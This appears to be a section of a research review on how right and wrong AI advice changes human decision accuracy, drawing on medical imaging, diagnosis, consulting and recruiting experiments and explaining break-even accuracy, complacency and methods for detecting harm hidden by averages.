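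Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was presumably larger among those who did.

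Everyone in the trial had access to AI recommendations, so the 28-point difference combines the gain from right advice with the harm from wrong advice, as in Gaube's experiment. The trial shows that the training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. But Sánchez points out that it can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

#### Changed diagnoses in brain MRI

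In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists diagnosed patients from 500 written descriptions of brain scans, first alone and then, six weeks later, with DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025. The AI showed its reasoning along with its diagnosis. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and their reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds.

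The diagnosis changed in 128 of the 500 cases. It went from wrong to right in 104 cases (20.8% of the total) and from right to wrong in 24 (4.8%), for a net improvement in accuracy of 16 percentage points.

Wrong advice could have done a lot of harm even though 81% of the changes were improvements. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the changes followed right or wrong advice. When DeepSeek-R1 had to give a single diagnosis on a larger set of reports, it was wrong 12.9% of the time, which would be about 65 of these 500 cases. If all 24 spoiled diagnoses were among those 65, the harm from wrong advice would be 37 points.

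The true figure could be quite different. The model suggested three possible diagnoses for difficult conditions, which made it less likely to miss the right one, and some radiologists may have changed their minds by chance after six weeks. Accuracy improved for every condition except bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), which the model sometimes mistook for another kind of bleeding. Wang and colleagues suspect that junior radiologists followed the model's mistakes.

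#### A voice assistant in simulated consultations

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses during it. In April and May 2025, thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had deliberately difficult conditions. Whether the doctor could see the assistant's suggestions was decided at random. Both the assistant and the simulated patients ran on versions of GPT-4o. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

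The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could check how often unaided doctors made the same mistakes as the AI. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the doctor could see the advice, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when the doctor couldn't. Most of the matching errors would probably have happened without the advice. After statistical adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate of matching errors by 17 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 3 points to an increase of 37.

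The paper's counts also allow an estimate of the gain and the harm in accuracy. The paper reports how many first diagnoses were correct and how many matched a right suggestion. The other correct first diagnoses must have come from consultations in which the suggestion was wrong.

| | First diagnosis right without advice | First diagnosis right with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | +18 |
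| Suggestion wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) | −18 |
| All consultations | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) | +6 |

The estimates of gain and harm each have a margin of error of about 15 points, even before accounting for the same doctors and conditions appearing repeatedly. They also assume that the assistant was right or wrong on the same kinds of consultations in both groups. This may not be quite true, because its suggestions could lead a doctor to ask different questions, and the answers could change its next suggestion.

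The study's main result looks more favourable. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was right in 75% of consultations with AI advice and 65% without. A doctor who can list three diagnoses can add the AI's suggestion without giving up their own, so wrong advice is less likely to do harm. The result matters if doctors use the list to choose further tests, but less if they start treatment straight away based on the first diagnosis.

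#### Fact-checks that don't reach a verdict

Berger and colleagues also include a non-medical experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, which used 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Participants judged whether each headline was accurate, with or without a fact-check from ChatGPT 3.5. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that such fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

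The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. But it called 20% of the true ones false, was unsure about 65%, and confirmed only 15% as true. The researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, so most of the errors were "unsure" responses rather than false verdicts. People may respond very differently to a false verdict than to no verdict, and a single figure for the harm from wrong advice would hide any such difference.

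#### How current these results are

The AI systems in these experiments all date from early 2025 or before, and newer models are considerably more capable. Few newer studies compare people working with and without AI. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial that made this comparison for doctors on open-ended diagnosis. The study by Cusacovich and colleagues appeared the following month.

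### What averages establish and what they leave out

Far more experiments report average performance than split it by whether the AI's advice was right. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, for example, pooled 106 experiments. Its averages are good evidence that AI help usually improves people's performance and that people usually fail to make full use of it, but they don't show how many decisions people got wrong because the AI misled them.

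In the one randomised trial in Sánchez's review, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors runs from −4 to 8 points.

The doctors may have ignored good suggestions, or they may have asked GPT-4 questions that produced worse answers than the researchers' own prompts did. Some may have gained from right advice while others lost from wrong advice. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but the average doesn't show which ones apply. A study could show this by recording what the AI told each doctor and whether it was right.

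Averages can also mislead readers about the balance of benefits and risks. Sánchez notes that trials are usually large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm, so finding no significant harm is weak evidence that the harm is small.

### Comparing the experiments

People's own skill limits how much right advice can help them and how much wrong advice can hurt them. It is therefore fairer to compare the share of their errors that right advice corrects with the share of their right answers that wrong advice turns into errors. The figures below are net changes, calculated from the results above.

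| Study | Errors corrected by right advice | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | 20% | 9% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 26% | 8% |
| Harada and colleagues | 39% | 21% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 50% | 60% |
| Eye-tracking study of mammograms | Not reported | 45% |

Part of the variation may come from when people saw the advice. Rainey's participants gave their own answer first and abandoned few right answers. In the experiments by Harada and Cusacovich, people saw the advice before committing to an answer, and both right and wrong advice had more influence. The datasets that Berger and colleagues combine include both arrangements. However, the experiments also differ in their tasks, their participants and how often the AI was wrong, so timing is only one possible explanation.

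The final table gives results in percentage points unless otherwise noted. For experiments where everyone received advice, it gives the difference in results between right and wrong advice.

| Study | AI or advice tested | Share of advice that was wrong | Gain from right advice | Harm from wrong advice | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | Ten datasets from studies published 2019–2024 | 23% | 5.5 | 5.3 | Yes, same people or separate groups |
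| Rainey and colleagues | X-ray image network, tested in 2021 | 43% | 13.4 | 4.8 | Yes, same people answered first |
| Eye-tracking study of mammograms | AI prompts | Deliberately high | Not reported | 32 (cancers the AI missed) | Yes, same people |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI, published in 2023 | 30% after the first ten cases | Gap of 37 to 60 | Included in the gap | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | Human advice, some labelled as AI, published in 2021 | 25% | Gap of about 40 (radiologists) or 38 (other doctors) | Included in the gap | No |
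| Nurses' experiment in AI Frontiers | Early warning tool, published in 2025 | Not reported | 53–67% better concern ratings | 96–120% worse concern ratings | Yes |
| Harada and colleagues | Lists of ten diagnoses, tested in 2021 | 50% | 10 to 11 | 8 | Yes, separate groups |
| Trial of 44 trained doctors | ChatGPT-4o with planted errors, tested in 2025 | 50% in one group, none in the other | Gap of about 28 | Included in the gap | No |
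| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025 | Not reported | Average uplift of 16 | Not separated | Yes, same people six weeks earlier |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o voice assistant, tested in 2025 | 38% | About 18 | About 18 | Yes, same doctors in other consultations |

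## When does an average gain hide harm on hard or unusual cases?

An average gain can hide harm when the AI is much less accurate on some kinds of cases than on others, because people may do worse with its advice on those cases but better on the rest. A hospital or a bank can often recognise a kind of case on which the advice does harm and stop showing advice for such cases, even though nobody can know in advance which individual recommendations will be wrong.

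### The arithmetic

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases in the running example are hard, and the advice is right on only half of them. Right advice still raises team performance by 10 points, and wrong advice still lowers it by 15.

| | Cases | Advice right | Right without advice | Right with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 200 | 100 | 130 | 125 | −5 |
| Other cases | 800 | 700 | 550 | 605 | +55 |
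| All cases | 1,000 | 800 | 680 | 730 | +50 |

On the hard cases, right advice prevents 10 errors and wrong advice causes 15. On the other 800 cases, right advice prevents 70 errors and wrong advice again causes 15. People respond to advice the same way in both groups of cases. Advice lowers their accuracy on the hard cases only because it is right 50% of the time there, below the 60% at which gain and harm cancel.

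The average uplift weights each group by its share of the cases. If w is the share of hard cases:

**average uplift = w × uplift on hard cases + (1 − w) × uplift on other cases**

In the example, the average gain is 0.2 × (−2.5) + 0.8 × 6.9, or about 5 points. People would get 735 decisions right instead of 730 if they saw no advice on the hard cases, but anyone who saw only the average gain would want to use the tool on every case.

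### A mammography trial with no average effect

Opposite effects can also cancel completely, so that a tool seems to have no effect. This may have happened in the British trial of computer-aided detection that Taylor and colleagues published in 2004. Its 50 readers, 30 of them radiologists, each examined mammograms from 180 women twice, once with marks from the program R2 ImageChecker and once without. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, although experts who later reviewed the films could see signs of them.

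Taylor and colleagues found that the software had no significant effect on *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer whom readers recall for further tests, or on *specificity*, the share of healthy women whom they don't recall. They also found no evidence that it affected able and less able readers differently.

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the data to see whether the software had helped in some situations and hindered in others. They described each cancer by its difficulty, d, which is the share of readers who missed it without the software. They described each reader by their discriminating ability, s, also without the software:

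**s = sensitivity + specificity − 1**

A reader who recalls healthy women as often as women with cancer scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two logistic regressions, one to the readings with the software and one to those without it. Each regression estimates the probability that a reader of a given ability recalls a cancer of a given difficulty. The effect of the software is the difference between them:

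**effect(d, s) = probability of recall with the software − probability of recall without it**

The effect might not rise or fall steadily with difficulty or ability, so the regressions could include squares, cubes and products of the two measures. A stepwise procedure added and removed these terms one at a time and kept a term only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty.

The result is a map of the software's estimated effect for every combination of reader and cancer. It showed a benefit for less able readers and a loss for the ablest ones. Povyakalo and colleagues used it to choose dividing lines at an ability of 0.65 and a difficulty of 0.5, and then went back to the original readings to compare the groups:

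| Readers and cancers | Sensitivity without the software | Change with the software | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, 45 easier cancers | 89.8% | +1.6 points | +0.3 to +2.8 |
| 6 most discriminating readers, 15 difficult cancers | 40.4% | −14.5 points | −25.7 to −3.4 |

The small improvement adds about 32 correct recalls across nearly 2,000 readings, while the large drop removes about 13 across only about 90. With the software, the best readers found about 26% of the difficult cancers, no better than the 29% that the other readers found without it.

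#### How far to trust the reanalysis

These results justify another study but don't prove harm. Povyakalo and colleagues call their method exploratory. They chose the dividing lines after seeing the results, and the confidence intervals don't account for that. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the best readers' decline.

It is also unclear whether wrong advice caused the decline. The software failed to mark most of the difficult cancers, which suggests that wrong advice was the cause. But when Povyakalo and colleagues looked separately at the cancers the software had marked correctly and those it had not, the best readers' sensitivity did not change significantly in either group. The largest drop in their regressions, 43 points, is for cancers the software had marked correctly, but that estimate is for a reader with an ability of 0.758, which only the best reader reached.

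### Studies of missing and misplaced marks

A later analysis of the same trial gives better evidence that the marks influenced readers in opposite directions. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) examined the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious area. They excluded the cancers that every reader had recalled, leaving 45 cancers with 82 cancerous areas.

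| Cancerous areas | Number | Change in how often readers judged them suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked by the software | 48 | +2.0 points |
| Not correctly marked | 34 | −3.7 points |
| All | 82 | −0.4 points |

The bottom row is the same weighted average as in the running example: (48 × 2.0 − 34 × 3.7) / 82 = −0.4. The gain and the loss were both statistically significant, though the gain was only barely so, and the average was not significant. This comparison doesn't select the best readers, so it avoids the main weakness of the other reanalysis.

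The forms also showed that readers made some correct decisions for the wrong reason. In about 13.5% of the recalls, the reader had missed the cancer and was worried about another part of the image. Such a recall might not lead doctors to the cancer, but a study that records only whether the reader recalled the patient will count it as a success.

The same researchers had earlier tested the effect of wrong output more directly in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had missed 20 of these cancers, a far higher proportion than in Taylor's trial. Twenty readers examined the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others later examined them without. Overall sensitivity was 52% with the marks and 68% without.

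| Cancers | Sensitivity with marks | Sensitivity without marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% | −25 points |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but the difference remained when they were excluded. Sensitivity for cancers with no marks at all was then 33% with the software and 54% without it.

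However, Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The readers with marks also found fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which the marks should have helped them find. This 9-point difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If it reflects the readers rather than the software, missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points.

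The readers had good reason to trust the software. All the readers who saw its marks had taken part in Taylor's trial, where the software performed much better, and nobody told them that it would now miss more cancers. It also put about two marks on a typical patient's images, most of them false alarms, so an image with no marks stood out. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched such images less carefully, or may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

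In a study by Taplin and colleagues, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. With the software, they found more of the visible cancers that it marked and fewer of those that it didn't. Zheng and colleagues varied the accuracy of the marks that seven radiologists saw, and found that less accurate marks led the radiologists to miss more cancers in unmarked areas.

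R2 ImageChecker is an old system, and newer ones use deep learning. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* is a meta-analysis of such systems for a three-dimensional form of mammography. It found that AI assistance made no significant difference to the performance of either junior or senior radiologists. As in Taylor's trial, this could mean that the AI had little influence or that gains and losses cancelled out.

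### When the AI is uncertain

Some groups of cases are easy to identify in advance because the AI's output includes its uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues used a 2019 algorithm that gives a probability for each condition on a chest X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in their experiment. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates towards the algorithm's but did not become more accurate on average.

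When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its predictions made radiologists more accurate. When the AI's predicted probability was in the middle of the range, radiologists made more wrong decisions with its predictions than without them. These effects cancelled out across all patients.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologists' own estimates without the AI. With the AI, radiologists improved on cases where they had been uncertain and got worse where they had been confident that a condition was absent. This pattern is less reliable than the one found by sorting cases by the AI's certainty, because some of it could be regression to the mean. Sorting by the AI's certainty avoids this problem because the AI's prediction for a given X-ray never changes.

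Agarwal and colleagues use a model of how people combine information to explain why an uncertain prediction would harm radiologists' accuracy when they could have ignored it. In the model that best fits their data, radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight and mistakenly treat it as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same image. Giving the prediction too little weight would only reduce the benefit of the AI, but treating it as independent can make people less accurate than they would be without it.

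Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 40%. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 40%. The AI has detected the same shadow and also reports 40%. It has added nothing new, so the estimate should stay at 40%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will count the shadow twice:

odds from the shadow alone = 1/4 × 8/3 = 2/3, or 40%

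odds if the shadow counts twice = 1/4 × 8/3 × 8/3 = 16/9, or 64%

A radiologist who recommends follow-up at 50% or above would now do so for this patient, although the evidence hasn't changed.

### Differences between people

An average can also hide people who consistently do worse with AI. Yu and colleagues estimated how AI changed the average error of probability estimates, on a 100-point scale, for each of 140 radiologists from the same experiment. The effects ranged from reducing a radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. Without the AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

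Some of this range is due to luck, because each radiologist read a limited number of cases. Yu and colleagues adjusted for this by moving each radiologist's result towards the average. After the adjustment, the half who benefited most improved by about 0.5 points, and the other half got worse by about 0.4. Splitting any group by its own results will produce a gap between the halves, but the adjustment makes it less likely that chance explains all of this one.

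A hospital would need to know in advance which radiologists would benefit, but Yu and colleagues could not predict this from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology or previous use of AI tools, even in combination. The accuracy of the AI's prediction was a much better guide to whether the AI would help. Looking for cases on which the AI tends to fail may therefore be more useful than looking for people it tends to mislead.

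### Tasks outside the model's ability

With a general-purpose language model, the hard cases can be whole tasks. In 2023, researchers tested GPT-4 with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group on two kinds of work. They had tried the tasks beforehand to check that GPT-4 could do one kind well from simple instructions but would struggle with the other.

In the first experiment, 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe by completing 18 tasks, such as dividing up the market and writing a press release. Graders scored their answers out of 10. The average score was 4.4 without GPT-4, 5.7 with it, and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and training in how to use it. The consultants with GPT-4 also worked faster.

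In the second experiment, 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company staff included details that changed the answer. Given the same material, GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion.

| | Right recommendation |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 71% |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% |

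On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points. The training seemed to lower it further, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

GPT-4 also made wrong recommendations more persuasive. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how clear and convincing each recommendation was. Among consultants who got the answer wrong, those with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher out of 10 than those without it. A manager reading these recommendations would find the errors harder to spot.

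The 19-point drop comes from a single task that the researchers designed to be difficult for GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of how often such losses occur. They also compared consultants with and without GPT-4, rather than sorting the results by whether GPT-4 had given each consultant the right answer. The model was the version available in April 2023, and current models would probably do much better on this task. The experiment still illustrates the problem well, because GPT-4 helped the same kind of people with one part of their job and misled them on another, and they had little way of telling the two apart.

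### Cases unlike those the AI knows

An AI may also be less accurate on cases that differ from its training or test data, such as images from another hospital. But lower accuracy doesn't always make its advice harmful.

The image network that Rainey and colleagues tested had performed well in the laboratory but got only 12 of 21 hospital examinations right. It still raised participants' average accuracy by 5 to 6 points if every examination counts equally. Given how much correct advice helped and wrong advice hurt in that experiment, advice only has to be right about 26% of the time to help on average.

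Low advice accuracy on unfamiliar cases is a warning sign, but it isn't enough to show harm. Researchers also have to measure how people respond to the advice on those cases, because they may respond differently than on ordinary ones.

### What makes the hidden loss larger

In the next table, we change one feature of the running example's hard cases at a time. Unless noted otherwise, people accept right advice on a third of the cases they initially got wrong, and wrong advice on a quarter of the cases they initially got right.

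| Hard cases | Change on hard cases | Change on other cases | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases, advice right on half | −5 | +55 | 5.0 points |
| The same, but people get 90% right alone | −19 | +55 | 3.6 points |
| The same as the first row, but people accept wrong advice on half of the cases they had right | −20 | +55 | 3.5 points |
| The same as the first row, but people get only 20% right alone | +22 | +55 | 7.7 points |
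| 20 cases, advice always wrong, people get 90% right alone and accept half of it | −9 | +53 | 4.4 points |

The second and fourth rows show why difficulty for the AI matters more than difficulty in general. If people rarely get the hard cases right alone, they have few correct answers to lose, and even advice that is right half the time helps them. The risk of harm is greatest on cases that the AI gets wrong but people can get right alone. This fits the mammography reanalysis, in which the only readers who seemed to do worse on difficult cancers were those who found the most of them unaided.

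People also lose more if the AI's errors are persuasive, as in the third row. A plausible argument or a good record on easier cases can make an error persuasive, and so can an absence of marks. In the 2004 mammography experiment, the software put no marks at all on nine of the 20 cancers it missed, and readers seem to have found this reassuring.

In the last row, people lose 9 of the 18 right decisions they would have made alone on the 20 hard cases, yet the average uplift is still 4.4 points. If these were 20 patients with a rare disease, the tool would halve the number of correct diagnoses and still look clearly beneficial. A larger study would not reveal this if it reported only the average.

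### How to look for hidden harm

#### Measure difficulty with separate readers

Researchers can define hard cases as those that people often get wrong without advice. They should use one unaided group to measure difficulty and a different unaided group as the baseline for measuring the effect of the advice. Otherwise, a case may look hard only because a few people in the group happened to get it wrong. People with advice will then tend to do better on that case even if the advice didn't help, and this apparent improvement can hide real harm.

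Suppose readers get a case wrong 30% of the time, and researchers call a case hard if at least half of the readers miss it. With five readers, the researchers would wrongly call this case hard about 16% of the time. With 50 readers, as in Taylor's trial, they would do so less than 1% of the time. That trial's measure of each cancer's difficulty is therefore much more reliable than its choice of the six best readers.

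The most harmful cases may be hard only for the AI, so grouping cases by how hard they are for people can miss them. Researchers should also group cases by features known before the decision, such as the AI's stated confidence, the type of patient or the hospital that took the image.

#### Choose the groups in advance

Researchers should decide which groups to compare, and where to draw the lines between them, before they see the results. If they find an unexpected pattern later, as Povyakalo and colleagues did, they can test it on new cases and readers. They can also look for patterns in one half of the data and check them in the other.

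#### Test the difference between groups

A significant benefit on easy cases and no significant effect on hard ones does not show that the advice works differently in the two groups. The study may simply have too few hard cases. Researchers need to test the *interaction*, which is the difference between the two effects:

**interaction = uplift on hard cases − uplift on other cases**

In the running example, this is −2.5 − 6.9 = −9.4 points. An interaction is harder to measure than an average because each group contains only some of the cases. If hard cases are a fifth of the total and results vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the interaction is 2.5 times that of the average uplift. A study just large enough to detect an average effect of a given size would need about six times as many cases to detect an interaction of the same size. Deliberately including extra hard cases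 reduces this number, as long as the researchers weight the groups correctly when calculating the average.

#### Allow for the number of comparisons

The more groups researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. With 15 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 54%.

Yu and colleagues checked whether each of three characteristics predicted the AI's effect on each of 15 X-ray findings, a total of 45 comparisons. Chance alone would be expected to produce about two p-values below 0.05, and only one was that low. Previous use of AI tools seemed to matter for oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs (p = 0.009). But this result was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of findings with the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among results reported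 as significant.

These corrections also make real harm harder to detect. Researchers can limit the problem by planning only a few comparisons, for the groups in which wrong advice would do the most damage. They should also report the confidence interval for each group. If the interval for a small group runs from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 20, the study has not shown that the advice is safe for that group, even if the average gain is large.

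## How does the model's error rate change the balance?

A more accurate AI gives people right advice more often, which would generally improve their decisions if they treated the advice exactly as before. But people tend to check an AI less closely when it rarely fails, and a new version may make mistakes on cases where they had learned to trust the old one. Each remaining error can then do more harm, even if the total harm falls.

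### Break-even accuracy

Advice makes no difference on average when the gain, p·b, equals the harm, (1 − p)·h. Solving for p gives the *break-even accuracy*:

**break-even accuracy = h / (b + h)**

In the running example, this is 15 / (10 + 15) = 60%. The AI is right on 80% of cases, so its advice helps.

The break-even accuracy depends on the people as well as the task. For the skilled person described earlier, who gets 90% right alone, b is 3.3 points and h is 22.5, so the AI must be right on 87% of cases before its advice helps. Earlier experiments give an equally wide range: 26% for Rainey's radiographers, 44% for Harada's doctors, 49% for the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, and 80% for Skitka's flight simulation. Skitka's figure is high because the students made almost no mistakes on their own on the events where the aid failed.

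The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If a spoiled decision costs k times as much as a rescued one is worth, the harm counts k times:

**break-even accuracy with costs = kh / (b + kh)**

If a spoiled decision is twice as bad as a rescued one is good (k = 2), the break-even accuracy in the example rises from 60% to 30 / (10 + 30) = 75%. For k = 10 it is 94%. An AI that is right on 80% of cases is worth using in the example only if k is less than about 2.7.

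The value of k often depends on what the AI recommends. Because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test, k is high when a screening tool labels a scan clear and low when it labels one suspicious. A hospital should therefore calculate a separate break-even accuracy for each label, using the gain, harm and costs for that label.

### The 70% rule of thumb

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, looked for a break-even point long before current AI. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies of automated aids that diagnose a situation but leave the decision to a person. Compared with working unaided, people no longer benefited from an aid once its accuracy fell to about 70%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts the threshold at 70–75% and adds that people often rely on a flawed aid anyway, to save their attention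 for other tasks.

This threshold is an average over many tasks, so it is a poor guide to any particular task. The aids' reliability explained only 41% of the variation in Wickens and Dixon's results, and the break-even accuracies above range from 26% to 87%.

### Why gain and harm change with the error rate

An AI's accuracy affects how much effort people put into checking its answers. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this as a choice between accepting the AI's answer and making the effort to find the right one.

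In a simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model, suppose checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort that cancels out a tenth of the benefit of a right decision. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, the person checks every case and gets them all right. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, the person accepts everything and gets 95% right. The better AI leads to worse decisions, although the person is behaving sensibly and saves a lot of work. In the full model, the AI's confidence varies between cases and people check only those where it is low, but the accuracy of their decisions still falls before it rises as the AI improves from useless to perfect.

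In the model, people who make an effort are always right, which exaggerates what people lose by not checking. Dell'Acqua chose this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and expects the dip to remain, though less symmetrical, if effort makes people more accurate but not always right.

The harm per error can also rise even if nobody changes their behaviour, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose half of the AI's 200 errors in the running example are obvious and spoil 6 decisions, while the other half are subtle and spoil 24. An update that fixes all the obvious errors reduces spoiled decisions from 30 to 24 but raises h from 15 points to 24. If the remaining errors are instead on cases that people also get wrong alone, h falls because people have fewer right answers to lose.

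Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024), in *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?*, tested how people respond to AIs whose skill varied with a low, medium or high amount of training. Participants played ten games of Connect Four. On each turn they proposed a move, saw the AI's recommendation and then made their final choice. Players improved with the highly skilled AI but soon plateaued, because they relied on it uncritically. They relied too little on the less skilled AIs. A better AI should therefore increase both the gain from right advice and the harm from wrong advice.

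However, people do not always follow advice from a highly accurate aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid with a discrimination (d′) of 3, which means it would be right about 93% of the time if it had no bias. The aid also displayed its level of certainty. Participants still made poor use of it and did worse than pairs of people working together usually do. The kind of error may also affect whether people follow advice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged an AI to be less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. An AI that makes few errors could therefore lose people's trust if those errors are on easy tasks.

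### Noticing rare errors

Complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system too little and so miss its failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, it is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment the paper describes, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that people who operate systems that fail only once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure.

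*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* tested this with simulated AI output. Participants searched images for a target letter while a mock model drew boxes around the letters it had supposedly found. As the model became more accurate, participants became faster and more accurate overall, but they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped looking carefully inside the boxes. When the model was poor, participants who recognised this searched the whole image and found more of the targets it had missed, while those who overestimated the model did much worse on the same images.

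People also miss rare things when no AI is involved, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that labellers missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, where 10% of the items were targets, the average labeller missed more than half of the targets. An accurate AI's errors are also rare, so the same effect may apply to people who review its output.

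Adding reviewers doesn't solve this problem if each one misses most of the errors. If three people each miss 55% of errors independently and the majority decides, the group will miss 57%. The labelling study also found that groups did worse than individuals where the average individual was usually wrong.

Visible failures can make people more careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, several participants said they checked later tasks more closely after noticing or hearing about a failure. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that some people check AI output only when something looks suspicious. If an AI's obvious mistakes disappear first, these people will have less reason to look for the ones that remain.

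### Does the total harm still fall?

The total harm is the error rate times the harm per error, (1 − p)·h. If the error rate halves, the total rises only if h more than doubles.

The next table shows how this could affect the running example. People's unaided answers to the 1,000 cases stay the same, and when the AI's advice is wrong, they would still have answered correctly on their own in 60% of cases. We assume that they accept more advice as the AI improves. The acceptance rates in the first row come from the original example, and we made up the rest.

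| AI error rate | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Decisions rescued | Decisions spoiled | Harm per error, h | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 25% | 80 | 30 | 15 points | 73.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 60% | 140 | 36 | 36 points | 78.4% |
| 5% | 67% | 80% | 200 | 24 | 48 points | 85.6% |
| 1% | 75% | 100% | 237 | 6 | 60 points | 91.1% |

(Acceptance rates cover only advice that contradicts the person's first answer.)

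The harm per error quadruples from the first row to the last. The number of spoiled decisions rises from 30 to 36, then falls to 6. It must eventually fall because wrong advice can only spoil decisions that people would have got right alone. In this example, an AI with an error rate below 5% would spoil fewer than the original 30 decisions even if people accepted all its advice.

The number of spoiled decisions could still grow if people used the better AI for many more cases. A hospital that relies on its staff to catch the AI's mistakes might also care more about the harm per error than the total harm.

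#### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua's experiment seems to show that a more accurate AI can lower overall performance. 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had the real applicants' test scores and could therefore check whether each decision was right. Each recruiter was randomly assigned no AI, a perfect AI, or one that was right about 85% or about 75% of the time. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was.

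Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI, followed their AI's advice more often and scored slightly lower. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right in 72.3% of cases without AI, 75.4% with the less accurate AI and 74.4% with the more accurate one. The one-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but a score that also took account of recruiters' confidence showed a barely significant one.

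Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The wording could have influenced how closely they checked the advice.

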